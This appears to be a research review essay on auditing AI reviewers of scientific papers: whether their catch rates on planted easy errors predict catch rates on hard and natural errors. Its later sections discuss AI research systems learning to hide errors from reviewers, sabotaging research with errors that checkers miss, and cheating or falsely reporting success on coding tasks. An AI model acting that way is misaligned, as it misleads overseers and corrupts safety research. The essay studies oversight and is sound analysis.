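| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The text mentions preliminary checks that the paper never reports | The abstract contradicts the main text |

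The next table gives the average catch rates, leaving out two small reviewers that caught almost nothing.

| Type | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 8.7% / 13.1% / 24.3% | 21.5% / 31.1% / 51.9% |
| Numerical | 53.6% / 58.7% / 72.0% | 57.0% / 69.6% / 71.1% |
| Mathematical | 47.3% / 40.4% / 59.3% | 54.8% / 58.5% / 64.4% |
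| General | 53.5% / 41.0% / 69.3% | 71.1% / 45.2% / 80.7% |

The systems caught more blatant errors than subtle ones in every row. With only 15 papers per field, chance could explain some of the differences. The upward trend was statistically significant for citations in both fields, but for numerical and mathematical errors it was significant only in machine learning.

A panel of three AI models decided whether each review had caught each error. One of the researchers also judged the reviews of one paper, without seeing the panel's decisions, and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel counted a catch that the researcher rejected, so the published catch rates may be slightly too high.

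### Size is not depth

Among general errors, the systems caught a higher share of subtle errors than of clear ones, by 12 percentage points in astrophysics and 26 in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to a typo being easier to spot than a mismatch between the methods and the results.

For the other types, blatant and subtle errors differ mostly in size. To catch 140 in place of 14, a reviewer has to compare the abstract with the main text, and the same comparison reveals 0.35 in place of 0.34. The larger discrepancy is harder to overlook or dismiss as rounding, but finding it takes no less reasoning. Some labels are also debatable. One change labeled "subtle" made a sum start at zero, so that its first term divides by zero, while one labeled "blatant" replaced a standard relativity formula with a similar-looking wrong one.

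The type of error affected catch rates more than its severity did. In astrophysics, the systems caught 54% of the subtle numerical errors but only 24% of the blatant citation errors. Within a type, the average odds of a catch were about 1.5 to 4 times as high for blatant errors as for subtle ones. In the model with one skill, the odds were 44 times as high for the invented easy errors as for the hard ones. So the three severities span only a small part of the range of difficulty that an audit using easy errors would have to cover, although the gap between subtle and blatant errors was much wider for some individual systems.

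Another test suggests that an error's form is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to catch. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model plant errors in 74 papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, and tested the strongest reviewers on 24 of those papers. Some errors were small edits to the mathematics, such as a changed sign or subscript, which a reader can in principle catch within a single equation. The others were false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments, which take more context to recognise.

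| Reviewer | Small maths edits | False claims | Faulty reasoning | Flawed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 47% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 46% | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| Reviewer3 | 19% | 28% | 10% | 35% |
| 'coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16% | 20% | 40% | 26% |

The small edits were the hardest type for the two best reviewers to catch. A changed subscript is one symbol among thousands, so it is harder to notice than a false claim that contradicts common knowledge or the rest of the paper. Many of the flawed experiments also had crude errors, like treating a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence. Sign changes take little effort to plant, but an auditor who used them as easy errors would have chosen some of the hardest ones in this test.

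### Better reviewers tend to be better at everything

Zubeldia and colleagues report that the systems rank in essentially the same order at every error severity, which supports using their ranking at one severity to predict their ranking at another. However, they give no rank correlation between severities. The systems' overall catch rates in astrophysics also ranged from 1% to 71%, and with differences that large, the order would probably stay the same under almost any change in the errors. It is less clear whether the order would hold among systems only a few points apart.

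A tougher test compares the error type the systems caught most often with the type they caught least. With the two weakest reviewers again left out, the systems' published catch rates on numerical and citation errors have a rank correlation of 0.96 in astrophysics and 0.87 in machine learning. So, with few exceptions, the systems that caught more numerical errors also caught more citation errors. But the ten reviewers are not independent, because several share a model or a prompt, and the long prompt improved nearly all of them on both types.

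The exceptions were mostly among the best systems, the ones an editor would choose between. Claude Code with the long prompt caught the most numerical errors in astrophysics (91%, against 80% for Skepthical) but far fewer citation errors than Skepthical (27% against 47%). Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, while Skepthical always tries to.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison between two sets of hard errors. Two AI models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planted errors that each undermined a central claim of a machine-learning paper. Each model then discarded the errors it judged too easy or could find itself. Of GPT 5's 9,154 errors, only 468 survived the filtering and could be turned into a readable paper. The final test had 713 errors, one per paper. Five models each returned up to ten suspicious passages per paper, and the table shows how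 often one of these contained the error.

| Model | Errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors planted by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

The errors that GPT 5 planted were harder for every model to catch, and the five models ranked in the same order on both sets. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly.

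Part of the agreement may come from some models having a lower threshold for flagging passages. GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine passages per paper and the others only four or five, so those two had more chances to hit the error in either set. If only each model's top passage counts, DeepSeek drops from second to fourth. But the two sets still give nearly the same ranking, differing only in whether GPT 5 or Grok comes first, so different thresholds can't explain all of the agreement.

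### Good reviewers miss different errors

AI reviewers overlap less in the errors they catch than the model with one skill predicts.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared which astrophysics errors different reviewers caught, and found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewers. Skepthical caught 80% of numerical errors and Claude Code caught 91%, but the correlation between their catches was about 0.04, out of a possible 0.63 given those catch rates. Each was therefore hardly any more likely to miss an error that the other had missed.

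Pooling several reviewers' catches shows the same thing. The best system that Litvak tested caught 71 of 100 errors, while all the general-purpose AI models together caught 91. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models running in the same system together caught 83% of the errors, while the best of them caught 72%. The fuzzers tested on Magma overlapped much more in what they caught.

This disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between models in what they overlook. Chance could explain some of it, because an AI model can catch an error in one run and miss it in the next, but when Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, the repeats found no additional errors.

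Averaged over many errors, reviewers' catch rates on easy errors can still predict how they rank on hard ones. But no fixed list of easy errors suits every AI reviewer, so an organisation would have to measure difficulty on the reviewer it uses. If it changes models, some of its easy errors may become hard ones.

### From the easy rate to the hard rate

The gap can be large. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught every blatant numerical error in both fields, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. In machine learning, it caught all 15 blatant errors, 14 of the 15 clear ones and 7 of the 15 subtle ones. A test with only blatant and clear errors would have made it look almost perfect at checking numbers.

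With so few errors, the rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the subtle errors runs from about 21% to 73%, and even 15 catches out of 15 are consistent with a long-run rate of about 80%. Still, the gap between the blatant and subtle rates is too large to explain by chance, and it appeared in both fields. Because of the ceiling effect, we can't infer from a blatant rate of 100% whether the subtle rate is 40% or 90%.

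Litvak's first set of errors was also too easy to reveal the differences between the general-purpose models, which caught between 36 and 71 of the 100 errors in the final set.

Catch rates on easy errors predict the level of catch rates on hard ones much better when neither rate is near 100% and the errors are of the same kind. In the test by Xi and colleagues, DeepSeek's odds of finding an error were 1.64 times as high on the easier set as on the harder one. Dividing the other models' odds on the easier set by 1.64 gives predicted catch rates on the harder set of 32% for GPT 5, 18% for Grok, 17% for Claude and 16% for Gemini. The actual rates were 31%, 19%, 16% and 14%. These are the most accurate predictions of this kind in the studies described here, but they were also easy to make, because the two sets differ little in difficulty. Both sets contain only errors that undermine a paper's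 main claims and that remained after a filter for easy errors, so we can't use them to work out how to predict catch rates on flawed arguments from catch rates on typos.

The same calculation fails when catching the harder errors requires something that catching the easier ones does not. Four of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested caught 79% to 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics. Their catch rates on citation errors were 18%, 21%, 22% and 47%. Applying the odds ratio from GPT-5.5 with the long prompt to Skepthical gives a predicted catch rate of about 19% on citation errors, but Skepthical caught 47%.

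The relationship also differed between the two fields. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught 80% of numerical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. It caught 18% of citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, a much larger difference, while Skepthical caught 47% and 53%.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI model sort the citation errors by what it takes to catch them. In machine learning, a reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. This difference explained only about a quarter of the improvement by the three AI models with the long prompt. Most of the rest probably came from the models' better knowledge of machine-learning papers. Skepthical depends less on such knowledge because it reads the cited papers. An organisation that worked out how easy and hard catch rates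 relate in one field would therefore have to measure both again before applying the result to another.

### Changing the instructions

None of these studies followed a reviewer over time. But Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same models with different prompts, so we can see whether a model's catch rates on easy and hard errors rise and fall together when the prompt changes.

The clearest case is Claude Code, which took about a minute and a half to read the paper and write its report with the one-sentence prompt. With the long prompt it took almost nine minutes, and over the whole astrophysics test it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers. If an organisation switched from the long prompt to the short one to save money, the catch rate in astrophysics would fall from 91% to 42% on numerical errors and from 27% to 9% on citation errors. The organisation would easily notice the first drop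 in a regular audit with numerical errors, and would be right to conclude that the reviewer had got worse at catching both kinds.

A third prompt, of 471 words, listed four things to check with a brief example of each. Three models and Claude Code were tested with all three prompts in both fields, so comparing each prompt with the next longer one gives 16 comparisons. The catch rates on numerical and citation errors moved in the same direction in 12 of them and in opposite directions in three. In the remaining one, the citation rate didn't change.

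All three exceptions occurred in machine learning, between the middle prompt and the longest. The numerical rate fell by 4 to 7 points, which is two or three errors out of 45, while the citation rate rose by 11 to 20 points. When the numerical rate changed by more than 8 points, the citation rate never moved in the opposite direction. This is fairly good evidence that the two rates move together when the change is large, though the comparisons reuse the same errors and so are not independent.

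In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt raised Claude Code's catch rate on numerical errors from 42% to 89%, but its rate on general errors fell from 44% to 33%. The same happened with Gemini and, to a smaller extent, Claude Opus. The prompt probably focused the models on the problems it listed and away from others, much as the editor's instruction did in situation 2 at the start. Measuring only the catch rate on planted numerical errors can therefore miss a decline on other kinds of errors.

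OpenAIReview gives a model a paper one passage at a time, along with neighbouring passages and a running summary of what came before. Nguyen and colleagues found that, compared with a single prompt, this raised GPT-5.5's catch rate on flawed experiments from 67% to 85%, but its rate on small maths edits only from 46% to 47%. If an organisation went back to a single prompt, its catch rate on flawed experiments would fall by 18 points, but an audit that planted only sign changes would show a drop of one or two points.

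The summary helps reviewers connect distant parts of a paper, but they can often find a wrong sign without it. An audit can detect a loss of attention to context only if reviewers need context to find its planted errors.

### Catches and false alarms

A prompt can also raise catch rates by making a model more willing to object. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for this by counting how many of the systems' objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in astrophysics:

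| Prompt | Claude: errors caught | Claude: objections that were false | GPT-5.5: errors caught | GPT-5.5: objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 37% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| 471 words | 53% | 19% | 69% | 17% |
| Nearly 6,000 words | 53% | 5% | 61% | 3% |

Claude caught the same share of errors with both longer prompts, but with the 471-word prompt almost a fifth of its objections were false. Catch rates alone would not show this difference. For GPT-5.5, the prompt with the highest catch rate also had the highest share of false objections, as we would expect if that prompt lowered the model's threshold for objecting.

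But more catches don't always come with more false alarms. In machine learning, the longest prompt raised GPT-5.5's catch rate from 64% to 81%. Its objections to the unaltered papers fell from 131 to 69, and its false objections from 12 to 9. A lower threshold for objecting can't explain that, so the prompt must have made the model better at finding errors of these types.

False objections were also concentrated in mathematics. In machine learning, 67% of objections about mathematics were false, compared with about 3% of those about general issues. The threshold for raising an objection can therefore be much lower for some types of error than for others, and an audit that counts false alarms should count them by type.

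### Several errors in one paper

If a review system reads some papers carefully and rushes through others, its catches should cluster in the papers it read carefully. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no clustering in astrophysics. The number of catches varied from paper to paper about as much as it would if each error had its own independent chance of being caught, so catching one error in a paper was little evidence that the system had caught the others.

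This is consistent with the evidence that easy and hard rates move together. In the one-skill model, catches are independent while the reviewer's ability stays the same. Software that applies the same prompt to every paper doesn't get tired, so its ability probably changed little between papers. If so, its catch rates differ only when someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. Human referees do get tired, so their catches may well cluster more.

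For an audit, this means that only the catch rate over many papers is informative. A reviewer who catches the planted error in one paper may still have missed other errors in it.

The researchers also tested whether a blatant error distracts an AI reviewer from a subtle one in the same copy, as satisfaction of search would suggest. Each altered copy had four errors. The systems caught 47% of errors when the most severe of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The drop from 50% to 45% could be due to chance (95% interval from a drop of 12 points to a rise of 1). Because no altered copy had just one error, the experiment can't show whether adding a single planted error to an otherwise sound paper has an effect.

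### When reviewers miss even the easy errors

These tests support the floor inference, since no system that was poor at finding the easier types of error was good at finding the harder ones. The two small reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues left out of the averages caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors, and at most 3% of all errors. Both were specially trained to review machine learning papers but did no better in that field. Gemini with the one-sentence prompt caught 13% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 4% of the citation errors.

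A low catch rate can still mislead if the reviewer keeps its reports short. Reviewer3 and 'coarse' list only the 5 to 10 most important problems in a paper, but Nguyen and colleagues typically planted dozens of errors in each. Neither system could have reported most of them, even if it had noticed them all. Similarly, if an audit plants one or two trivial errors in a paper, a sensible reviewer may leave them out to make room for something serious.

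A reviewer's catch rate in one field may also fail to predict its catch rate in another. Reviewer3 caught none of the planted errors in the mathematics papers but about half of those in the genomics papers, though each field had only three papers.

Reviewers can also miss errors because they lack the evidence to spot them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, using a paper about a research project that their AI system had carried out. They planted misstatements of the results in it and gave eight people an hour each to find errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had an AI assistant that could search the complete record of the project.

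The four people with only the paper and the code found one planted error between them. Those with the assistant found 3.5 each on average. The groups were tiny, and the published results don't separate easier errors from harder ones, so the study can't show whether people who caught one kind also caught the other. But the first group's catch rate was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall.

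Access to the record mattered just as much for AI reviewers. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from a project report and asked an AI model to find the altered ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalized both missed errors and false alarms, the model scored 0.97 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report. The altered claims were the same both times, so how hard they were to catch depended on what the reviewer could look up.

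Reviewers had trouble catching omissions even when they had a record to consult. In reports by a different AI system, one alteration removed a warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI reviewers missed the omission, although the evidence was still in the record, scattered over several experiments. Similarly, every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions.

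## Do the errors of automated research resemble the planted ones?

The reviewers in the previous section mostly searched for errors that a tester had planted in papers written by people. An organisation that uses AI for research needs to catch natural errors in the AI's work. Natural errors in human papers are easier to study, because authors and readers have documented some of them.

### Errors that authors admitted

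Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 such errors from 83 papers for the SPOT benchmark. They started with authors' notes on withdrawn papers and readers' comments on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published work. About 27,000 of these pointed to a specific flaw. The team kept only papers from 2024 or later whose authors had acknowledged the error, and dropped any error that a reader could find only with outside data or code.

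The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, caught 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its reports matched a listed error. Its catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. It found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four attempts, but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which caught 6% of the errors overall, found 44% of the duplicated figures in four attempts.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested automated reviewing on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of them (55%) with a single prompt. Google's tool, which runs on the same model but splits each paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, caught 26 (90%).

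Some of the rise from 21% comes from the test itself. Jayaram and colleagues used the type of error that o3 was best at catching, and counted any equivalent description of the error as a catch. The tool can also search the web, where the corrections and retractions were public by 2026. Still, a catch rate of 90% is impressive because the papers' authors had missed these errors.

### The same checkers on planted and natural errors

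To find out whether planted errors are good stand-ins for natural ones, researchers have to test the same checkers on both. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, did this with code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in some of the code and to make sure that an AI critic missed them at least some of the time. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a human rater had already noticed, so they were typically easier for people to spot.

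The checkers ranked differently on planted and natural bugs. CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained mostly on planted bugs, caught many more of them than ChatGPT did. But on code with natural bugs, one version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this version was more cautious about what it reported. It had also received less training overall than ChatGPT.

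Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested four review systems on 1,164 contradictions they had planted in 257 AI papers, and then on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. The team's own system caught over 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best. It also did best on the withdrawn papers, but caught only 16% or 26% of the errors, depending on how closely a review had to match the author's explanation.

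All four systems did worse on the natural errors than on the planted ones. This may be partly because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning. Some planted contradictions may also have been easy to spot, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit with the sentences around them. The order of the second and third systems on the withdrawn papers depended on how strictly the researchers matched the errors, so the study only supports using planted errors to predict which system will do best on natural ones.

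The largest comparison is *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), which tested 22 models on mismatches between a paper and its code. In one such mismatch, the paper describes averaging a set of scores but the code takes the highest one. Users of the code or researchers trying to reproduce the results found 92 natural mismatches, and GPT-5 planted another 543 by editing code. The table shows the catch rates of the eight best models.

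| Model | Natural mismatches caught | Planted mismatches caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% |

Across all 22 models, the correlation between the two catch rates was 0.94, which is strong evidence that a model's rank on planted errors predicts its rank on natural ones. But the models ranged from very weak to strong, catching between 3% and 47% of the natural mismatches. Among the eight models in the table, the correlation was only about 0.47. Some of the change in their order is probably chance, since five points on the natural mismatches is only about five errors. GPT-5 also seems to have had an advantage on the errors it had planted.

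Even among good models, catch rates on planted mismatches don't reliably predict how high catch rates on natural ones will be. GPT-5's catch rate was 29 points lower on natural mismatches than on planted ones, while GPT-OSS 120B's was only 3 points lower. The different mix of errors explains only about three points of GPT-5's gap. Models found it hardest to notice when a paper left out something important that the code did, and such omissions made up 32% of the natural mismatches but only 12% of the planted ones.

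The natural mismatches also varied in difficulty depending on who found them. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 60% of those that users reported on GitHub, but only 36% of those that researchers found when reproducing a paper. Half of the mismatches found by researchers were omissions from the paper.

Lists of natural errors are also incomplete. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 70 of GPT-5's reports that matched nothing on their list, 60 were correct. SPOT counts every such report as a false alarm, so o3's reports may have been correct more often than the 6% suggests. However, Son and colleagues concluded from expert case studies that unlisted errors were very unlikely.

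Studies of fake citations give mixed results. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the fake references that the testers made by altering entries, but only 66% of those that a language model generated. In *CiteAudit* (2026), a commercial detector flagged 72% of 467 fake citations from the real world and performed similarly on planted ones. How well planted errors imitate natural ones therefore depends on how the tester makes them, even for errors this simple.

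An error can also look natural without being typical. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote faulty programs in the style of students. Human judges mistook 84% of them for students' work and rated the errors more plausible than real ones. But about two thirds of the simulated errors were wrong conditions or boundaries, while real students' mistakes were messier. Asking people whether planted errors look real would not have revealed this difference.

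### Errors in papers written by AI

Researchers have begun to document the errors in papers that AI systems produce from start to finish, and some are easy to catch. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 75 such papers in *ScientistOne* (2026), 15 from each of five systems. In the worst case, 21% of the references were to works that don't exist. A program can catch most of these by looking up each reference in a database.

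Other errors are hard to catch from the paper alone but easy to catch with the code. When Meng and colleagues reran each system's code, they reproduced the reported score for only 42% of one system's papers. For the four systems built by others, the description of the method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers, depending on the system. In 2025, Joeran Beel and colleagues tested Sakana's AI Scientist, an early system of this kind. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), five of the system's twelve experiments failed, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

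Unlike many planted errors, these can be consistent with the rest of the paper. A tester who changes 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract makes it contradict the other sections, but an AI system that misreads a result early on may use the wrong number in every later step. Meng and colleagues point out that the paper can then look coherent because the same error appears in every section. A reviewer who is excellent at comparing the abstract with the tables would find nothing wrong.

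Omissions are even harder to catch. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two AI research systems an invented classification task. Both sometimes used only part of the data provided, or made their own, without mentioning it in the paper. When choosing which experiments to report, both also favoured those that had done well on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. An AI auditor that saw only the papers was right 51% of the time about whether they had such flaws, about as well as guessing. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time. In a later version of the study, the figures were 54% and 82%.

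Weak research design is the hardest to classify, because reviewers may disagree about whether it is an error at all. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write 166 papers on AI without human help, and volunteers reviewed 140 of them. Besides problems with integrity, the reviewers repeatedly found experiments that were too narrow and methods with serious limitations. Planting an experiment too narrow to support its conclusion takes a tester much more thought than planting an invented reference, which takes seconds.

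These studies show that AI research contains plenty of easy errors as well as hard ones, but they don't report what share of all errors each kind makes up.

### What gets past a checker

Even if planted and natural errors were equally difficult at first, the natural errors left after review would be harder on average. Suppose a set of AI-written papers contains 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and a checker catches 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Once the reported errors are corrected, 4 easy errors and 14 hard ones remain, so the hard share rises from 20% to 78%.

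| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one review | 4 | 14 | 78% |
| After a second, equally good review | 0.2 | 9.8 | 98% |

The first review catches 82% of the errors and the second only 44% of the rest, although the checker is no worse. The table assumes that the second review is as likely to catch a given error as the first was, even if the first missed it. If the same AI model reviews the papers again, it may well miss the same errors, as the models did when Litvak ran them three times.

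A different checker can find errors that the first one missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its report agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. In a separate test without such reports, a second rater lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

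### Training a system to satisfy its reviewers

Developers may also train an AI research system by rewarding it for work that reviewers approve. The system then learns to avoid the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose training cuts each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, so that new papers contain 4 easy errors and 14 hard ones before review. Review leaves about 10 errors, compared with 18 before the training, so the research has improved even though nearly all the remaining errors are hard.

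The system could learn to hide errors instead of avoiding them. For example, a system penalised for a mismatch between two tables might learn to leave one out. Suppose a quarter of the 76 easy errors that disappear become hard ones in this way. New papers then contain 4 easy errors and 33 hard ones, and about 23 survive review, compared with 18 before training. The checker catches only about 14 errors, down from 82, so the research appears to have improved greatly. With these numbers, training does more harm than good if more than about 15% of the easy errors become hard ones.

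The checker catches 95% of easy errors throughout, so planting more of them would not reveal the change. An AI system that sabotaged research would further weaken the link between catch rates on easy and hard errors, because it could choose errors it expected checkers to miss.

### The argument of Bowkis and colleagues

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think undetected errors are especially dangerous in research on whether AI systems are safe. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI does much of the research behind an overall estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system.

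Some of this research has clear right answers, such as whether a program runs. Other tasks depend on judgments that people often get wrong, such as what a laboratory honesty test implies about a system's behaviour in the world. A system trained on human approval will learn to make the same mistakes. Later experiments usually expose wrong ideas in physics, but in this research the decisive test may be the release of the system itself.

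Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research should be harder to find.

The reason closest to the example above is optimisation for approval, where training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. There is good evidence that current systems sometimes present failed work as a success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Reviewers can also be poor judges. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, and another in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score. So work can clearly win approval without being correct, but the claim that training will make errors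 steadily harder to notice is still a prediction.

The next premise is that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers don't know to look for them. For example, an AI might put a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. There is evidence that the mistakes differ, but not that this makes them harder to catch. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), programmers said that bugs in model-written code were generally different from human bugs but easy to diagnose. Misunderstandings of the task and missing special cases were harder to diagnose, but they were also more like human bugs. The models in that study are now very old, so the pattern may have changed.

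Errors in AI research may also be more correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Suppose ten papers conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Each paper may be sound given its stated assumptions, so the error would then be in combining them as if they were independent. Planting errors in single papers can't test whether reviewers would notice that mistake.

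Copies of a model almost certainly share weaknesses. We can only predict how much this raises the correlation between the conclusions of AI-written papers, compared with papers by people who read the same literature. Using models from several developers should reduce the correlation, since AI reviewers overlook different errors, but the models could still share assumptions common in their training data.

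The volume of AI research is the easiest premise to support. Tang and colleagues got no reviews for 26 of their 166 papers. Jayaram and colleagues report that submissions to three large AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to 45,000 in 2025, and they suspect that AI writing contributed. More papers mean more errors, and reviewers in a hurry miss more of them. A larger body of evidence also has more hidden connections between its parts. But no study here measures how much the catch rate falls as the volume of AI research grows.

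The last premise is that research on very capable AI may rely on arguments people can't follow, for instance because they use unfamiliar concepts. This is purely a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues give no current example. If it comes true, some errors would be impossible rather than just hard for human checkers to recognise, even with unlimited time.

### Replies

Many of the errors in current AI research are still easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and developers can prevent some of them. The system that Meng and colleagues built checks every claim against its source while writing, and none of the 337 references in its papers were invented. The system's developers designed the audit, which gave it an advantage, but looking up references is a fairly objective test. These points are reassuring about today's errors but less so about later ones, because removing the easy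 errors makes those that remain harder on average.

A more important reply is that stronger models may also be better at catching errors. The results on SPOT support this. So does an experiment by Teo and colleagues, in which replacing the GPT model in an older review system with a Claude model considerably raised the system's catch rate. In the example where training turned a quarter of the easy errors into hard ones, 23 errors survived review. If a better checker caught 60% of hard errors instead of 30%, about 13 would survive, fewer than before the training.

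But better models don't always catch more hard errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked citations in court opinions, some of which the testers had altered. The models caught nearly all the easy errors but only 37% to 61% of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer hard errors than two of Anthropic's less capable models. It also raised the fewest false alarms, so its threshold for flagging an error may have been higher. More reasoning time raised GPT-5.4's catch rate on the hard errors from 49% to 60%.

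Testers can score a checker on a wrong proof or a false citation because they know the answer. The tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues also differ from these tests in that nobody can reliably tell whether a judgment is correct, so developers can't measure a checker's catch rate or easily train it to improve. They might train it on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break a difficult judgment into parts that people can assess. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches promising but unproven. The first relies on much the same assumption as an easy-error audit, that performance on tasks we can check predicts performance on tasks we can't.

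More access can also make hard errors easier to find, as it did for the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested. AI systems can record every step of their work, which human researchers rarely do, so some of their errors could be easier to find than human ones. A complete record helps less when the mistake is in what the researchers concluded from it.

No study here shows whether checkers improve faster than errors become harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose one experiment that would help answer this. One team would prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that escape different kinds of review.

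## Can an easy-error audit serve as an early warning for automated research?

Suppose a laboratory uses AI systems for much of its research and has people and AI reviewers check the resulting papers. Every quarter, the laboratory plants easy errors in some papers and records the share caught. A fall in that share is much more informative than a steady high share, because only some causes of worse checking lower the catch rate on easy errors.

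### Four cases

| | Hard catch rate falls | Hard catch rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy catch rate falls** | Correct alarm: reviewers are overloaded, or an AI reviewer has a cheaper prompt | Needless alarm: reviewers no longer report slips, or the new planted errors are harder |
| **Easy catch rate holds** | Missed decline: the topics are harder, or the research system has adapted to its reviewers | Correct silence: nothing important has changed |

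Overloaded reviewers read everything less closely, so they miss more errors of both kinds. Airport screeners show a similar pattern with threats projected into X-ray images. According to a newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, one study found that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A shorter prompt can have the same effect on an AI reviewer. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the one-sentence prompt cut Claude Code's overall catch rate in astrophysics from 61% to 29%. An easy-error audit would reveal both problems.

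An alarm is needless when the easy rate falls for a reason that doesn't affect hard errors. For example, a manager may have limited reviews to five comments, so reviewers leave out the easy errors. The laboratory can ask reviewers whether they saw the planted errors and chose not to report them. It can also give the previous quarter's errors to the same AI reviewer again, to see whether this quarter's are harder. Needless alarms take up staff time, which is acceptable if they are rare.

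A missed decline is more serious, and a change of topic can cause one. With the long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 84% of the numerical errors in machine-learning papers and 79% in astrophysics papers, but it caught 58% and 21% of the citation errors. If a laboratory moved from machine learning to astrophysics, an audit using numerical errors would show a fall of five percentage points, which could be mistaken for chance variation, while the catch rate for citation errors fell by 37 points. Different AI models planted the errors in the two fields, so some of the difference may come from the errors rather than the topics.

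The audit would also miss a research system that has learned to avoid or hide the errors its reviewers catch, because planted errors measure the checker's performance, which would stay the same while the research changed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* treats this as a game in which AI research and AI review adapt to each other.

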